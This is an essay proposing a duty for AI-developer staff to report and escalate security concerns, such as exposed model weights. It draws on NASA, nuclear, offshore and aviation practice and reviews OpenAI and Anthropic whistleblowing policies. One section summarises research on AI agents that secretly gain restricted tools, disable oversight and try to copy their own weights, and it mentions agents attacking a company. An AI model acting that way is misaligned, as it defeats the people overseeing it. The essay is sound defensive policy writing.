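Engineers who worried about the space shuttle Columbia spoke up, at least at first. During its launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't tell how badly it had damaged the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph it in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images in its August 2003 report.

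The head of the group that studied the launch film made the first request on 17 January, to a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale. Four days later a contractor's manager phoned another official, Lambert Austin, on behalf of worried employees. That day Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, also e-mailed his own engineering department to ask whether it could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance". He had already written on Sunday 19 January to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and he never received an answer, according to the report's text on Spaceflight Now.

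Austin phoned the Defense Department on 21 January, Hale did so the next morning, and the military began to prepare. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None of them did, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham had not asked the team analysing the strike, and she has said publicly that she did not know they wanted pictures. The board noted that managers took Rocha's request for something the engineers would merely like to have, partly because he had sent it through his department instead of the mission's own chain of command.

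The engineers then heard that they could get pictures only if there was a "mandatory need." When the board later asked them what that meant, most shrugged. They needed pictures to find out how serious the damage was, but they had to show that it was serious before they could get any.

Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and reminded his managers of the posters on NASA's walls telling staff to say so if something was not safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He later told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. The next day a colleague in mission operations offered to try to get the pictures through her own channels, but he declined because the same managers would have had to approve the request. NASA's most senior safety official also heard about a possible request and said he would defer to the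 shuttle's managers. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven crew members died.

Ham and others had believed that nothing could be done for a damaged shuttle anyway. The board thought a rescue by a second shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had understood the damage early enough.

NASA already had posters encouraging staff to speak up. But no rule required anyone to respond when they did, and once Rocha had raised the matter with his manager, he felt it was no longer his place to press it.

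### The dissent route NASA built

The board also found that the shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it. It recommended an independent engineering authority. NASA (2013) traces both its technical authorities and its protection of dissenting opinions to the board's report. Technical authorities are engineers, safety specialists and medical officers who oversee a project without answering to its manager. According to NASA's governance handbook (2023), the agency appoints and funds them separately from the projects to keep them independent.

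NASA's technical authorities also look after a procedure called Formal Dissent. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains it to staff at NASA's Goddard centre. Anyone, however junior, can use the procedure once a decision has been made, if she disagrees with it on clear grounds and believes it is bad enough for NASA to need a ruling from higher up. Both sides agree on what the dispute is about and set out the risks as they see them, and a manager decides. If the dissenter still disagrees, she can appeal level by level, as far as the head of the agency. The technical authority must help her through the process, and NASA forbids retribution.

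The bar for such a dissent is deliberately high. An earlier set of NASA training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, called it "a big deal" and gave examples of milder disagreement, such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

Formal Dissent would have given Rocha a next step, and somebody whose job was to take it with him. It might not have got him the pictures, because the procedure requires dissenters to make a well-supported argument based on data, and the data were what he was asking for. It also begins only after someone has made a decision, so it is a poor fit for most security weaknesses, which nobody decides to create. Contractors at an AI developer may be able to read the model weights, for example, because somebody copied an old settings file.

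A procedure also cannot make up for poor leadership. In February 2026 NASA reported on the troubled 2024 crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner. According to Scientific American, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was one of "decision-making and leadership".

### Duties that already exist

Other industries go beyond a right to object and make reporting mandatory. In the United States, a 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence requires people with a security clearance to report certain things about themselves, including foreign travel and some foreign contacts. They must also report colleagues who show signs of trouble, such as unexplained wealth, drug misuse or an unwillingness to follow security rules. Someone who fails to report can lose their clearance.

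The case of Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba, shows both the value of such reports and how easily an organisation can waste one. In 1996 a colleague told a security official, on little more than a gut feeling, that she might be under Cuban influence. The official interviewed her, learned nothing and filed his notes. Because he had kept the report and remembered the interview, he was able to pass on her name about four years later, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington. This helped the FBI to catch her.

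The Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposes a similar duty, called behavioural observation, on everyone with unescorted access to a nuclear plant. They must report behaviour by others that might endanger the plant's safety or security. A supervisor who receives a report must promptly pass it to a reviewing official, who reconsiders the access of the person reported. Workers therefore don't have to decide what the behaviour means before reporting it.

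Offshore oil and gas workers have a duty to act as well as report. Under US rules adopted after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people, everyone on a platform has the authority and the responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Others must comply at once, and only the person in overall charge may restart the work. However, this duty can be hard to act on, because stopping a rig is expensive and everyone can see who did it. The companies on Deepwater Horizon already had stop-work policies before the explosion, but nobody used them when a critical pressure test gave results that should have worried the crew.

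An AI developer could give its staff a narrower version of this power. Any engineer should be free to refuse to copy weights to a machine she thinks is unprotected. Only the security officer should be able to shut down another team's system, because someone who doesn't understand the system could crash a training run or warn a thief that the company has noticed him.

### A duty in five parts

The rule below borrows from all of these. The time limits are judgements, and a company would have to adjust them to its size.

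| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Staff must report unnecessary access to model weights, a security control that is missing or switched off, a person trying to get around one, or an AI agent acting outside its task. It doesn't matter whose job it is |
| Threshold of evidence | A specific observation that could matter is enough. Nobody has to prove it, and nobody should test a weakness by using it |
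| Recipient | The security officer on call, who then deals with the owner. A concern about the security team goes to a named board member |
| Deadline | One hour if weights may be exposed now, otherwise the end of the next working day. The officer replies just as fast and names the person who will handle it |
| If nobody answers | The reporter goes to the security chief, and then to the named board member. Her duty ends when one of them takes the concern on, or explains in writing why it needs no action |

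Suppose an evaluation researcher, whose job is to test what models can do, looks up where a model is stored. She notices that a group containing all of the company's outside contractors can read everything in that store. The access may be harmless, because the files might be encrypted or the contractors might need them. Dozens of people have opened the same page before her. Another team owns the store, and the engineer who runs it is far senior to her.

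If the company only invited reports, she might well close the page. Under the duty, she doesn't have to work out whether the access is a mistake. She notes the store, the group and the time, and calls the security officer. She doesn't open a file to check, because that would put an unexplained read in the logs and might later look like theft. She doesn't mention it in a general chat channel either, as contractors may be reading it. The officer removes the access and checks the logs for anyone who has copied the files.

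The owner might say that his team knows about the problem and will fix it after the next training run. If the researcher had gone only to him, the report would probably have gone no further. But because the officer received it, the officer decides whether the fix can wait and sets a date.

Or an hour might pass without a reply. Rocha stopped at about this point, out of respect for the chain of command. The rule tells the researcher to phone the security chief, so she can do it without defying anybody. If the senior engineer is annoyed, she can tell him that the rule gave her no choice.

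The security team should be able to handle the false alarms this duty produces. If a developer has 3,000 employees who each make one report a year, and each report takes 20 minutes to check, the team will have 12 reports and four hours of work per working day. That is affordable for a company whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The greater danger is that the officer gets used to harmless reports and skims the one that matters. Concrete triggers help, and so does telling people what became of their reports, because they learn what is worth reporting. The officer should never make anyone feel foolish for a false alarm, because colleagues will hear about it and may hesitate to report their own concerns.

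### When the suspicious insider is an AI agent

Developers increasingly give AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, the same kinds of access that employees have. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) that most American insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. They list behaviour that researchers have observed in tests, including secretly gaining access to restricted tools, disabling oversight and trying to copy a model's own weights elsewhere. They caution that a model that does this in a test built to provoke it will not necessarily do so in ordinary use. But OpenAI's agents attacked a real company in July 2026, so developers can hardly treat the possibility as remote.

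An engineer who sees an agent read a password file that its task doesn't require will probably take it for a bug and restart the agent. That may destroy the evidence, and if the same thing is happening on five other teams, nobody will connect the cases. The duty should therefore require her to pause the agent if she can, keep its logs and report what she saw. If agents can read the company's chat, she should report it by phone.

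The threshold for reporting an agent can be very low, because a mistaken report does the agent no harm. But agents often behave oddly, so to avoid too many reports, the duty has to be limited to particular acts, such as using credentials that nobody gave the agent, switching off a log, or contacting an outside system without permission.

### Reports about people

A mistaken report can do real harm to a colleague, and a company where people watch one another for signs of disloyalty is an unpleasant place to work. It may also be less safe, since people who feel watched tend to confide less. When few employees are working for an adversary, even a low rate of mistaken reports can mean that most of the people reported are innocent. If three of 3,000 employees are working for an adversary, and their colleagues report all three along with 1% of everyone else, about 30 of the 33 people reported will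 be innocent.

For this reason the duty should cover what people do, such as asking for access they don't need or borrowing a badge, and leave out how they seem. It should not copy the parts of the clearance rules that deal with drink, debt or mental health. A duty this narrow might have excluded the report about Montes, which a colleague made on a gut feeling, but a developer could accept such reports without requiring them. The limit seems reasonable for a private company, which has neither a counter-intelligence service to investigate hunches nor the courts to correct its mistakes.

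Foreign-born staff have the most to fear from a duty to report, and AI developers employ many of them. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, after several cases against academics collapsed and critics complained that it cast suspicion on people because of their ties to China. The OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a conference room was also suspected of spying, and prosecutors later said they knew of no evidence of spying. A report under the duty should therefore describe an act that would be just as suspicious if anyone else had done it. Nationality, accent and family abroad are not grounds for a report. The company can check once a year whether reports about foreign-born employees turn out to be unfounded more often than other reports, which would mean that colleagues are reporting them for their background rather than their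 conduct.

The duty to report on oneself is easier to apply fairly. Everyone, whatever their nationality, should have to report a stranger who offers money for details of the company's systems. Someone who reports the first approach has done nothing wrong yet and is much harder to blackmail later.

Finally, a duty to escalate means employees can get into trouble for not reporting something. After a theft, investigators will find that 40 people opened the page showing the contractors' access, and somebody will ask why only one of them called. Most of the 40 will have been looking at something else. The duty should apply to what a person noticed and understood, not to what they could have noticed, and the company should discipline only those who knew and chose to say nothing.

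The company should also protect employees who report late. In the seizure experiment, people who did not seek help within the first few minutes never did, and an employee who has kept a concern to herself for a week also faces the embarrassment of explaining the delay. If she expects a reprimand for missing the one-hour deadline, she has good reason to stay silent. The company should thank her for reporting and fix the security problem.

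## Building the route a concern travels

Under the duty to escalate, the evaluation researcher phones the security officer about the contractors who can read the model store. The company's response determines whether her call was worthwhile and whether a colleague who hears about it will ever report a concern. Somebody has to receive and acknowledge the report, judge how urgent it is and protect the weights in the meantime. Somebody then has to investigate, reach a decision and answer her in writing, and she needs a way to appeal if the answer is bad.

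### Taking the report in

Anonymous reporting attracts people who would otherwise keep quiet, especially when the concern is about an executive, but the investigator can't call back to ask which of two servers the reporter meant. A two-way system partly solves this problem. According to OpenAI (2026), its Integrity Line has taken anonymous reports around the clock since April 2024, and investigators can use it to question reporters without learning their identities. But anonymity is often weaker than it looks. If only three people know about a vulnerability, a report about it narrows the possible sources to those three, and the access logs show who opened the page.

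The alternative to anonymity is confidentiality, where the officer knows who called but doesn't tell the system's owner. This is probably the best choice for reports of exposed weights, because the officer can ask the caller questions immediately. An anonymous line suits less urgent concerns and concerns about powerful people.

Some companies pay an outside firm to run the hotline. Anthropic uses a service called NAVEX for anonymous reports, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI developers who want to raise concerns. Staff may more easily trust an outside firm to protect their names. But the hotline's operators cannot revoke anyone's access, and a detailed report puts a description of an unfixed vulnerability into another company's database. Callers should therefore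 give only enough detail to get a security officer involved.

A report can also go to a lawyer or to an engineer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf in any resulting dispute. A lawyer knows what the law requires and can stop a manager from taking unwise action against the reporter, but probably can't tell what a permission group does. A security engineer understands permissions and can fix the vulnerability, but may be friends with the person who created it. The company can use both by having the engineer receive and act on urgent reports while a compliance officer gets a copy and makes sure that nothing stalls.

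None of this helps staff who don't know the route exists. For its campaign page *AI Companies*, AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. At least one former insider said that managers were automatically notified when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, taking it would have looked like a warning sign. Training everyone in their first week removes this problem, because attendance then doesn't suggest that someone has a concern.

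### The first hour

An automatic e-mail shows only that a report arrived. A useful acknowledgement comes from a person, names whoever is handling the case and gives the time of the next update. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the Objective-See Foundation, went without one when his team reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. He told Frenkel and colleagues that the report languished in OpenAI's official programme until he wrote to friends at the company and to Dane Stuckey, its security chief, who were all responsive. A junior contractor without friends at the company would not have had this way around the delay.

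The tone of the first reply matters too. When the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI how it had broken in, Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Employees who saw the message before the apology may have wondered how he would take bad news from them.

The urgency of a report of suspected weight theft depends on how quickly a thief could copy the files. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. Copying them takes about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, about four and a half hours at one gigabit, and almost two days at 100 megabits. Replying within two working days is reasonable for a complaint about expenses, but a thief could finish copying the weights in that time.

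The officer has several ways to protect the files in the meantime. Removing the contractors' access is the safest, but it may interrupt their work and would alert any thief among them. Leaving the access in place and watching might catch the thief, but it risks losing a file that nobody can get back. The officer could also cap the traffic leaving the store, which would let people keep working while limiting how much anyone could take.

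For weights, I would not be tempted by the trap.

Removing the access unnecessarily would delay the contractors by a few hours, but the company could lose the model if the officer wrongly waits. The officer should save the logs, cap the traffic, and then remove the access unless someone can quickly show a need for it.

### How a nuclear plant sorts its reports

Every American nuclear plant has a corrective action programme, because federal quality rules require operators to identify and correct problems promptly. When a problem is serious, operators must also find its cause and prevent the problem from recurring. Anyone on site can write a condition report, a short form describing what they saw. The threshold for reporting is low, so a missing label qualifies as well as a leaking valve, and a plant typically collects several thousand reports a year.

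When a report concerns safety equipment, a licensed operator on shift first decides whether the equipment can still do its job. If it can't, the plant acts at once, before anyone has worked out the cause. A group of managers, who usually meet every working day, then grades the reports by significance and gives each one an owner and a due date. The owner of a minor fault fixes it. For a serious fault, a team looks for the root cause, senior managers review its findings, and somebody checks months later whether the fix worked. Staff also label the reports by type so they can spot a problem that is only visible across, say, ten trivial reports about similar valves.

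An AI developer could copy most of this. In the contractor case, the officer should first find out whether anyone can take the weights now, and can wait until Monday to ask who copied the old settings file. Once the team finds the cause, it should search for other stores set up from the same file.

The programme can also fail, as it did at Davis-Besse while acid was eating through the reactor lid. Workers reported deposits on the lid and clogged filters in a radiation monitor, which they eventually had to change every couple of days. The plant changed the filters, cleaned up some of the acid and closed reports without finding the leak. Too many reports can also be a problem. In 2016 the American nuclear industry concluded that its programmes had filled up with trivia, and began handling the least important items elsewhere.

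Many employees at a plant can search the reports. A developer would have to make one change, letting only the people working on a security hole see its details until they have closed it.

### Someone other than the owner

The engineer who runs the store knows it best but has the most to lose from an embarrassing answer, so someone else should investigate with his help. An engineer from another team will understand the system, but may soon need the store engineer's cooperation on other work. Internal auditors are more independent but often less technical. An outside firm is the most independent, but hiring one lets more outsiders near the weights. For the concern about the contractors' access, an engineer from another team who reports to the security chief on this case is probably enough. If the concern is about the security chief, the company needs the outside firm.

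Nuclear plants have a separate office, called an employee concerns programme, for workers who don't trust the ordinary route or have tried it without result. Its staff work outside the plant's management chain and usually report to a senior executive. They interview the worker, agree with her on who may know her name, and investigate the concern or find someone who can. They enter any technical fault in the corrective action programme without her name, and they tell her what they found.

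The Nuclear Regulatory Commission encourages these programmes but has no general rule requiring them. It has occasionally gone further, as in October 1996, when it ordered the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut, which had handled employees' concerns badly, to draw up a plan for handling them and to pay for an independent group to oversee the plan. The order stayed in force until 1999. Ordinary programmes have no such overseer, and the plant pays their staff, so the staff's independence depends a good deal on the executive they report to.

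### Decision, written answer and appeal

After the investigator finds the facts, somebody has to decide what to do about them. If the owner decides, his deadline will influence the decision. The security chief is a better choice for most cases, with the chief executive able to overrule in writing.

The researcher should get an answer in writing as well. If she hears only that the case is closed, she may reasonably assume that nobody looked into it. A good answer includes what the investigator found, what the company will do and by when, and how she can appeal. The company may have to leave out a colleague's punishment or the details of an unfixed vulnerability, but it can tell her that something is missing and why.

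Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who think the agency has made a wrong decision can file a differing professional opinion. The employee sets out the agency's position, why she disagrees and what could happen if she is right. A manager then appoints a panel of three people who were not involved in the decision, one of them from a list the employee proposes. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the dispute, and the panel interviews people and writes a report. The director of the office concerned makes a written decision, which the employee can appeal to the agency's top executive.

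Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the reactors harder than their licence allowed for, and that the reactors should not run until the operator had shown they were safe. The panel disagreed, the office director accepted its view, and the commission's top executive rejected Peck's appeal in September 2014. The reactors ran throughout the process, which took 14 months.

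The way the panel is chosen is worth copying, because a dissenter who picked one of the judges will find it harder to dismiss the result. I would not copy the procedure's pace. The decision also rests with a senior manager whose own office may have taken the disputed position, a problem a developer can avoid by sending the appeal to its board.

Directors can rarely judge a permission setting, so they need a technical adviser who does not work for the security chief. They should also have to reply to employees who raise concerns. According to Reuters's sources, OpenAI employees took their security concerns to the directors, and some came away believing that management cared more about speed. If a named director had been required to give them reasons by a set date, the outcome might have been the same, but the employees would have known whether anyone had weighed the risk.

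### What developers have put in writing

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. The new version separates misconduct, such as bypassing access controls, from "AI safety concerns", such as a model that behaves dangerously. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, includes a procedure for reporting breaches of the policy. The table uses the July 2026 version.

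| Procedure | Who receives a report | Deadlines | Who looks into it | The board's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | None | Dedicated staff for misconduct; the responsible team for business and policy choices | Audit committee, for certain categories |
| OpenAI, 2026, misconduct | The same, plus Compliance and security investigators | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Audit committee, if the allegations are serious |
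| OpenAI, 2026, AI safety | Normal working discussion first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | None | Compliance, with subject experts | Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" |
| Anthropic, 2026, breaches of its scaling policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive outside that officer's reporting line | "Promptly" | Not specified | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of confirmed serious ones |

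Under its 2024 policy, OpenAI sent a concern about a business or policy decision back to the team responsible for that decision. The new safety track improves on this by bringing in Compliance. But Compliance checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this is "not considered a formal investigation". The 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. In the main text of the 2026 version, OpenAI does not repeat this ban, but it promises to respect the reporter's anonymity, including when investigators send her questions, and states that it cannot trace her through the reporting line's data.

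The researcher would have trouble placing her report. The contractors' access came from an old settings file, so nobody has bypassed a control and the problem isn't clearly misconduct. It fits better under safety, where OpenAI lists weaknesses in data governance as an example, but that track has no deadline. Because OpenAI's categories depend on whether someone did wrong, they don't account for how soon someone needs to act to protect the weights. OpenAI presumably has a security team on call for such problems, and she should phone it first and turn to the policy if the team doesn't respond.

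At Anthropic she would have to connect the access to a breach of the scaling policy. She might be able to, because the company promises either to keep its practices in line with the protections described in its published risk reports or to track and report noteworthy changes. But few people would know those reports well enough to notice a discrepancy. The procedure has better links to the board than OpenAI's. Directors hear about every report of a possible breach, even unfounded ones, and a director must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct. AIWI reported that in December 2025 reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. It matters who receives them because the officer also helps to approve model releases.

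Much less is public about the other large developers. In January 2026 AIWI noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not yet published their whistleblowing policies. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed developers about their policies. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and some internal policies, which it said also cover safety concerns when no specific rule has been broken. xAI said that its policy covers violations of laws and regulations, and left the survey's other categories unticked. Going by that answer, an xAI engineer who reported that model weights were being stored carelessly but legally could not be sure the policy covered her. Outsiders can't check either company's answers against its unpublished policies.

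All three have since published fuller safety frameworks describing how they judge and limit their models' dangers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of the leading Western developers sometimes lack clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. Where decision authority is unclear, someone with a concern may not know whose decision she is questioning.

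### What AIWI praised and what it found missing

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and sent the company 13 recommendations. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment, found that the new version addresses eight of them at least partly and called it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier AI company. OpenAI said it began the revision before seeing the recommendations.

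AIWI singled out three improvements at OpenAI. Compliance now coordinates the reports, which reduces the legal team's conflict of interest. Safety concerns have their own category and review process. The company has also committed to deadlines and to checking on some reporters 30 to 45 days after a case closes.

AIWI praised OpenAI's deadlines without noting that they cover only reports of misconduct. An employee who reports a badly monitored model test therefore cannot count on an acknowledgement within two days, or within any set period.

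AIWI also found several gaps:

- Employees who disagree with the outcome have no stated appeal and no direct path to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
- It is unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives.
- OpenAI promises to ask reporters for consent before revealing their identity only in the appendix for the European Union.
- The promises against retaliation may not be enforceable beyond what the law already provides.
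- OpenAI does not describe how it monitors whether the system works.

The policy also omits some things that California law requires, such as monthly updates to the reporter. AIWI assessed only the written policy and acknowledged that OpenAI may do all of this in practice. AIWI also campaigns for stronger protections, so one would expect it to find gaps. Still, anyone can read the policy and confirm that it offers no appeal, and an employee who is nervous about reporting has only the policy to rely on.

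### The e-mails about model tests

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel and colleagues, who broke the story in The New York Times on 29 September 2026, report that executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Two employees also said staff had raised similar concerns for months, and had asked about vulnerabilities in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. Each time, they said, the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

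Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company takes any security report seriously, has internal channels for safety issues, and acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers found. He said it recognised "a need to move faster", had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He did not dispute in his published reply that the exchange took place. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its account should be read with some care, but its reporters saw the messages.

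The newspaper reported that executives received the two employees' warning and answered it, although its headline says that OpenAI ignored them. The missing step was an investigation by someone independent of the owner. The executives who judged the warning also wanted the models out on time, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone without a stake in the schedule examined how good the monitoring was. Their answer, "the tests must proceed", therefore addressed the schedule but not the risk.

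It is not clear whether the employees also used the Integrity Line or whether it would have helped. Poor monitoring is one of the examples listed under OpenAI's safety track, where Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. Compliance could have concluded that top executives had done so and closed the case, or it could have sent the matter to the board's committee. The policy allowed an independent review of the monitoring but did not require one.

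The executives may have had reasons that the e-mails don't show, and better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. An independent engineer with two days and access to the test logs could have given them a much better basis for deciding.

### A timetable for exposed weights

The timetable below is illustrative, and a company would have to adjust the times after practising it. In this example, the researcher calls at 6 p.m. on a Friday.

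| Time after the call | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Takes the details, gives her a case number and tells her not to test the access | Security officer on call |
| 1 hour | Saves the logs where the store's owner can't alter them, caps outgoing traffic, removes the contractors' access | Security officer |
| 4 hours | Checks whether anyone in the group has read the files, and how much data has left | Security officer, with a second engineer |
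| 24 hours | Appoints an investigator from outside the owner's team and updates the researcher | Security chief |
| 3 days | Finishes the search for other stores with the same settings and closes any holes | Security team |
| 14 days | Delivers findings, with the owner's comments attached | Investigator |
| 17 days | Decides in writing on the permanent fix, its owner and its date | Security chief |
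| 20 days | Sends the researcher a written answer and explains how to appeal | Compliance officer |
| 34 days | Last day for her to appeal | Researcher |
| 48 days | Answers any appeal in writing, with reasons | Named board member |
| 90 days | Tests whether the fix has held, then closes the case | An engineer who did not make the fix |

The one-hour limit works only if the store already has a cap on outgoing traffic. At one gigabit per second, a thief could take about 450 gigabytes in that hour, less than a quarter of a two-terabyte model, but at 10 gigabits per second he could copy the whole model twice. The contractors may also have had access for months before anyone noticed, so checking the logs at four hours matters as much as cutting off their access.

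If that check finds a large transfer that nobody can explain, the case becomes an incident. The chief executive and the board are told that night, and outside investigators start at the weekend. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for laboratory staff the California and EU rules on reporting incidents to the authorities. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The investigator's 14 days are therefore too long to wait before telling the regulator.

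The logs may also have a gap, perhaps because someone turned off logging to save money. The officer then can't show that the weights stayed put, and should treat the case as a possible theft until other evidence, such as the network provider's traffic records, rules that out.

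## Handling mistakes and near misses so that people report them

The contractors could read the model store because an engineer had copied an old settings file. He may well realise this weeks before the researcher opens the page, and he could fix the settings in a minute. But if he fixes them without telling anyone, nobody will check whether a contractor has already taken the files. Whether he phones the security officer depends a good deal on how the company treated the last person who admitted a mistake.

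### Why both extremes fail

If a company detects one unauthorised copy in ten from its logs, and everyone who makes such a copy gets the same reprimand, an engineer who confesses is certain to be reprimanded, while one who keeps quiet has a 10% chance. The company could punish people more harshly for hiding their errors, but at these odds the penalty would have to be more than ten times as bad as the one for confessing, and some people would still gamble. It is simpler not to punish people who confess honestly.

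Denmark did roughly this for its air traffic controllers in 2001. A new law made them report certain events, kept the reports confidential and protected reporters from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. The air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Some of the rise must have come from making reporting compulsory, and more reports do not prove that flying became safer. But most of these events had presumably been happening all along without managers hearing of them.

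Punishing nobody causes a different problem. If an engineer skips a slow security check, finishes a day early and hears nothing about it, his colleagues learn that the check is optional. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this gradual acceptance of departures from the rules the "normalization of deviance". Kroll and colleagues count it among the lessons the AI industry has yet to learn.

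### Just culture as a procedure

In a just culture, an organization accepts honest errors, corrects risky habits and punishes recklessness. The psychologist James Reason popularized the idea in the 1990s, and the safety consultant David Marx later worked out the three categories for hospitals. Someone who makes an honest error meant to do something else. Someone with a risky habit chose the act, but either no longer sees the danger or thinks it is justified. A reckless person knows the danger is serious and goes ahead without a good reason.

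The security officer first protects the weights. An investigator outside the reporting line of the person who made the mistake then finds out whether that person meant to do what she did, whether she knew the rule and could realistically have followed it, and whether she saw the danger. Before deciding, the investigator applies what Reason called the substitution test, asking whether a competent colleague with the same training, information and deadline would have done the same.

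The easiest way to run the test is to describe the situation to three people who do her job, without saying how it ended, and ask what they would have done. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes how hindsight draws attention to what an operator did wrong and away from what made sense at the time. The chapter builds on the work of the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs. If all three would have done what she did, the company should change that environment, because the next person will do it too.

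The table applies the procedure to a researcher who copies model weights to an unapproved machine.

| What happened | Judgement | What happens to her | What the company changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script sent the files to the wrong machine by default. She noticed 20 minutes later and phoned the security officer | Honest error | The officer thanks her | The default setting |
| The approved transfer takes two days, so her whole team uses the unapproved machine, and so did she | Risky habit | Her manager explains the danger and sets a date after which copying this way will be a breach | The slow transfer, and the manager's habit of looking away |
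| The security officer had told her in writing to stop. She did it again to save a day | Recklessness | Formal discipline, and she loses access to the weights | Nothing, unless a manager pressed her to do it |

The copy is equally dangerous in all three cases, and whether a thief finds it is mostly luck. If a thief found the copy she made by accident and nobody found the one she made after the warning, a company that punishes according to the damage would punish her more for an honest error than for being reckless.

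The procedure has weak points. When a whole team has drifted into a bad habit, everyone on it passes the substitution test, including the manager who let the habit continue. The researchers should be excused, but the manager should not. A thief can also pretend to have made a mistake. The officer should therefore check the logs the same way after every confession, and credit a confession only if it came before the person had reason to think she had been caught.

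Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who writes about safety, raises the deeper objection that nothing in an act itself marks it as reckless. Someone has to make that judgment, usually a manager, and he may prefer to call a researcher reckless rather than admit that he approved a bad default setting. Putting one of the researcher's peers on the panel and letting her appeal would help, but wouldn't remove the problem.

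### Punishing people who fail phishing tests

Many companies mildly punish honest errors. They send staff imitations of the phishing e-mails that attackers use to steal passwords, and record who clicks. Employees who click may have to take a course or, after several failures, see their manager.

In a study published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through ten simulated phishing tests over eight months. Employees who received training failed only 1.7% less often than those who did not. The wording of the message mattered far more. The least convincing e-mail fooled 1.8% of the people who received it, and the most convincing, about a change to the holiday policy, fooled 30.8%. A penalty is hard to justify when nearly a third of the staff, including many competent people, make the same mistake. Even at 1.8%, 54 people at a developer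 with 3,000 employees would click, and an attacker needs only one. The developer should spend the effort on logins that don't work with a stolen password alone, such as those that require a physical key.

An earlier study by Daniele Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested more than 14,000 employees of one company with simulated phishing e-mails over 15 months. Employees who saw a training page after clicking became more likely to click later, perhaps because they felt safer. A button for reporting suspicious e-mails worked much better. The first reports of a new message arrived within minutes, and employees kept using the button throughout the study.

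Neither study tested reprimands or lost bonuses, and direct evidence on those is thin. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises against punishment because people who fear reprisals will not report their mistakes promptly, if at all. This advice is not an experimental result, but it fits what is known. A harsh penalty would have to prevent a great many clicks on phishing links to make up for one employee who enters a password on a fake page and tells nobody.

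Phishing tests can also damage employees' goodwill toward the company. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent its staff an e-mail promising a $650 Christmas bonus. About 500 people clicked and learned that they had failed the test and would have to retake the training. GoDaddy apologised. A developer that wants to keep such tests could record the time until the first report, but not the names of those who clicked.

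### Aviation's confessional

Pilots have been reporting their own mistakes for half a century. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

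The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no such power, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

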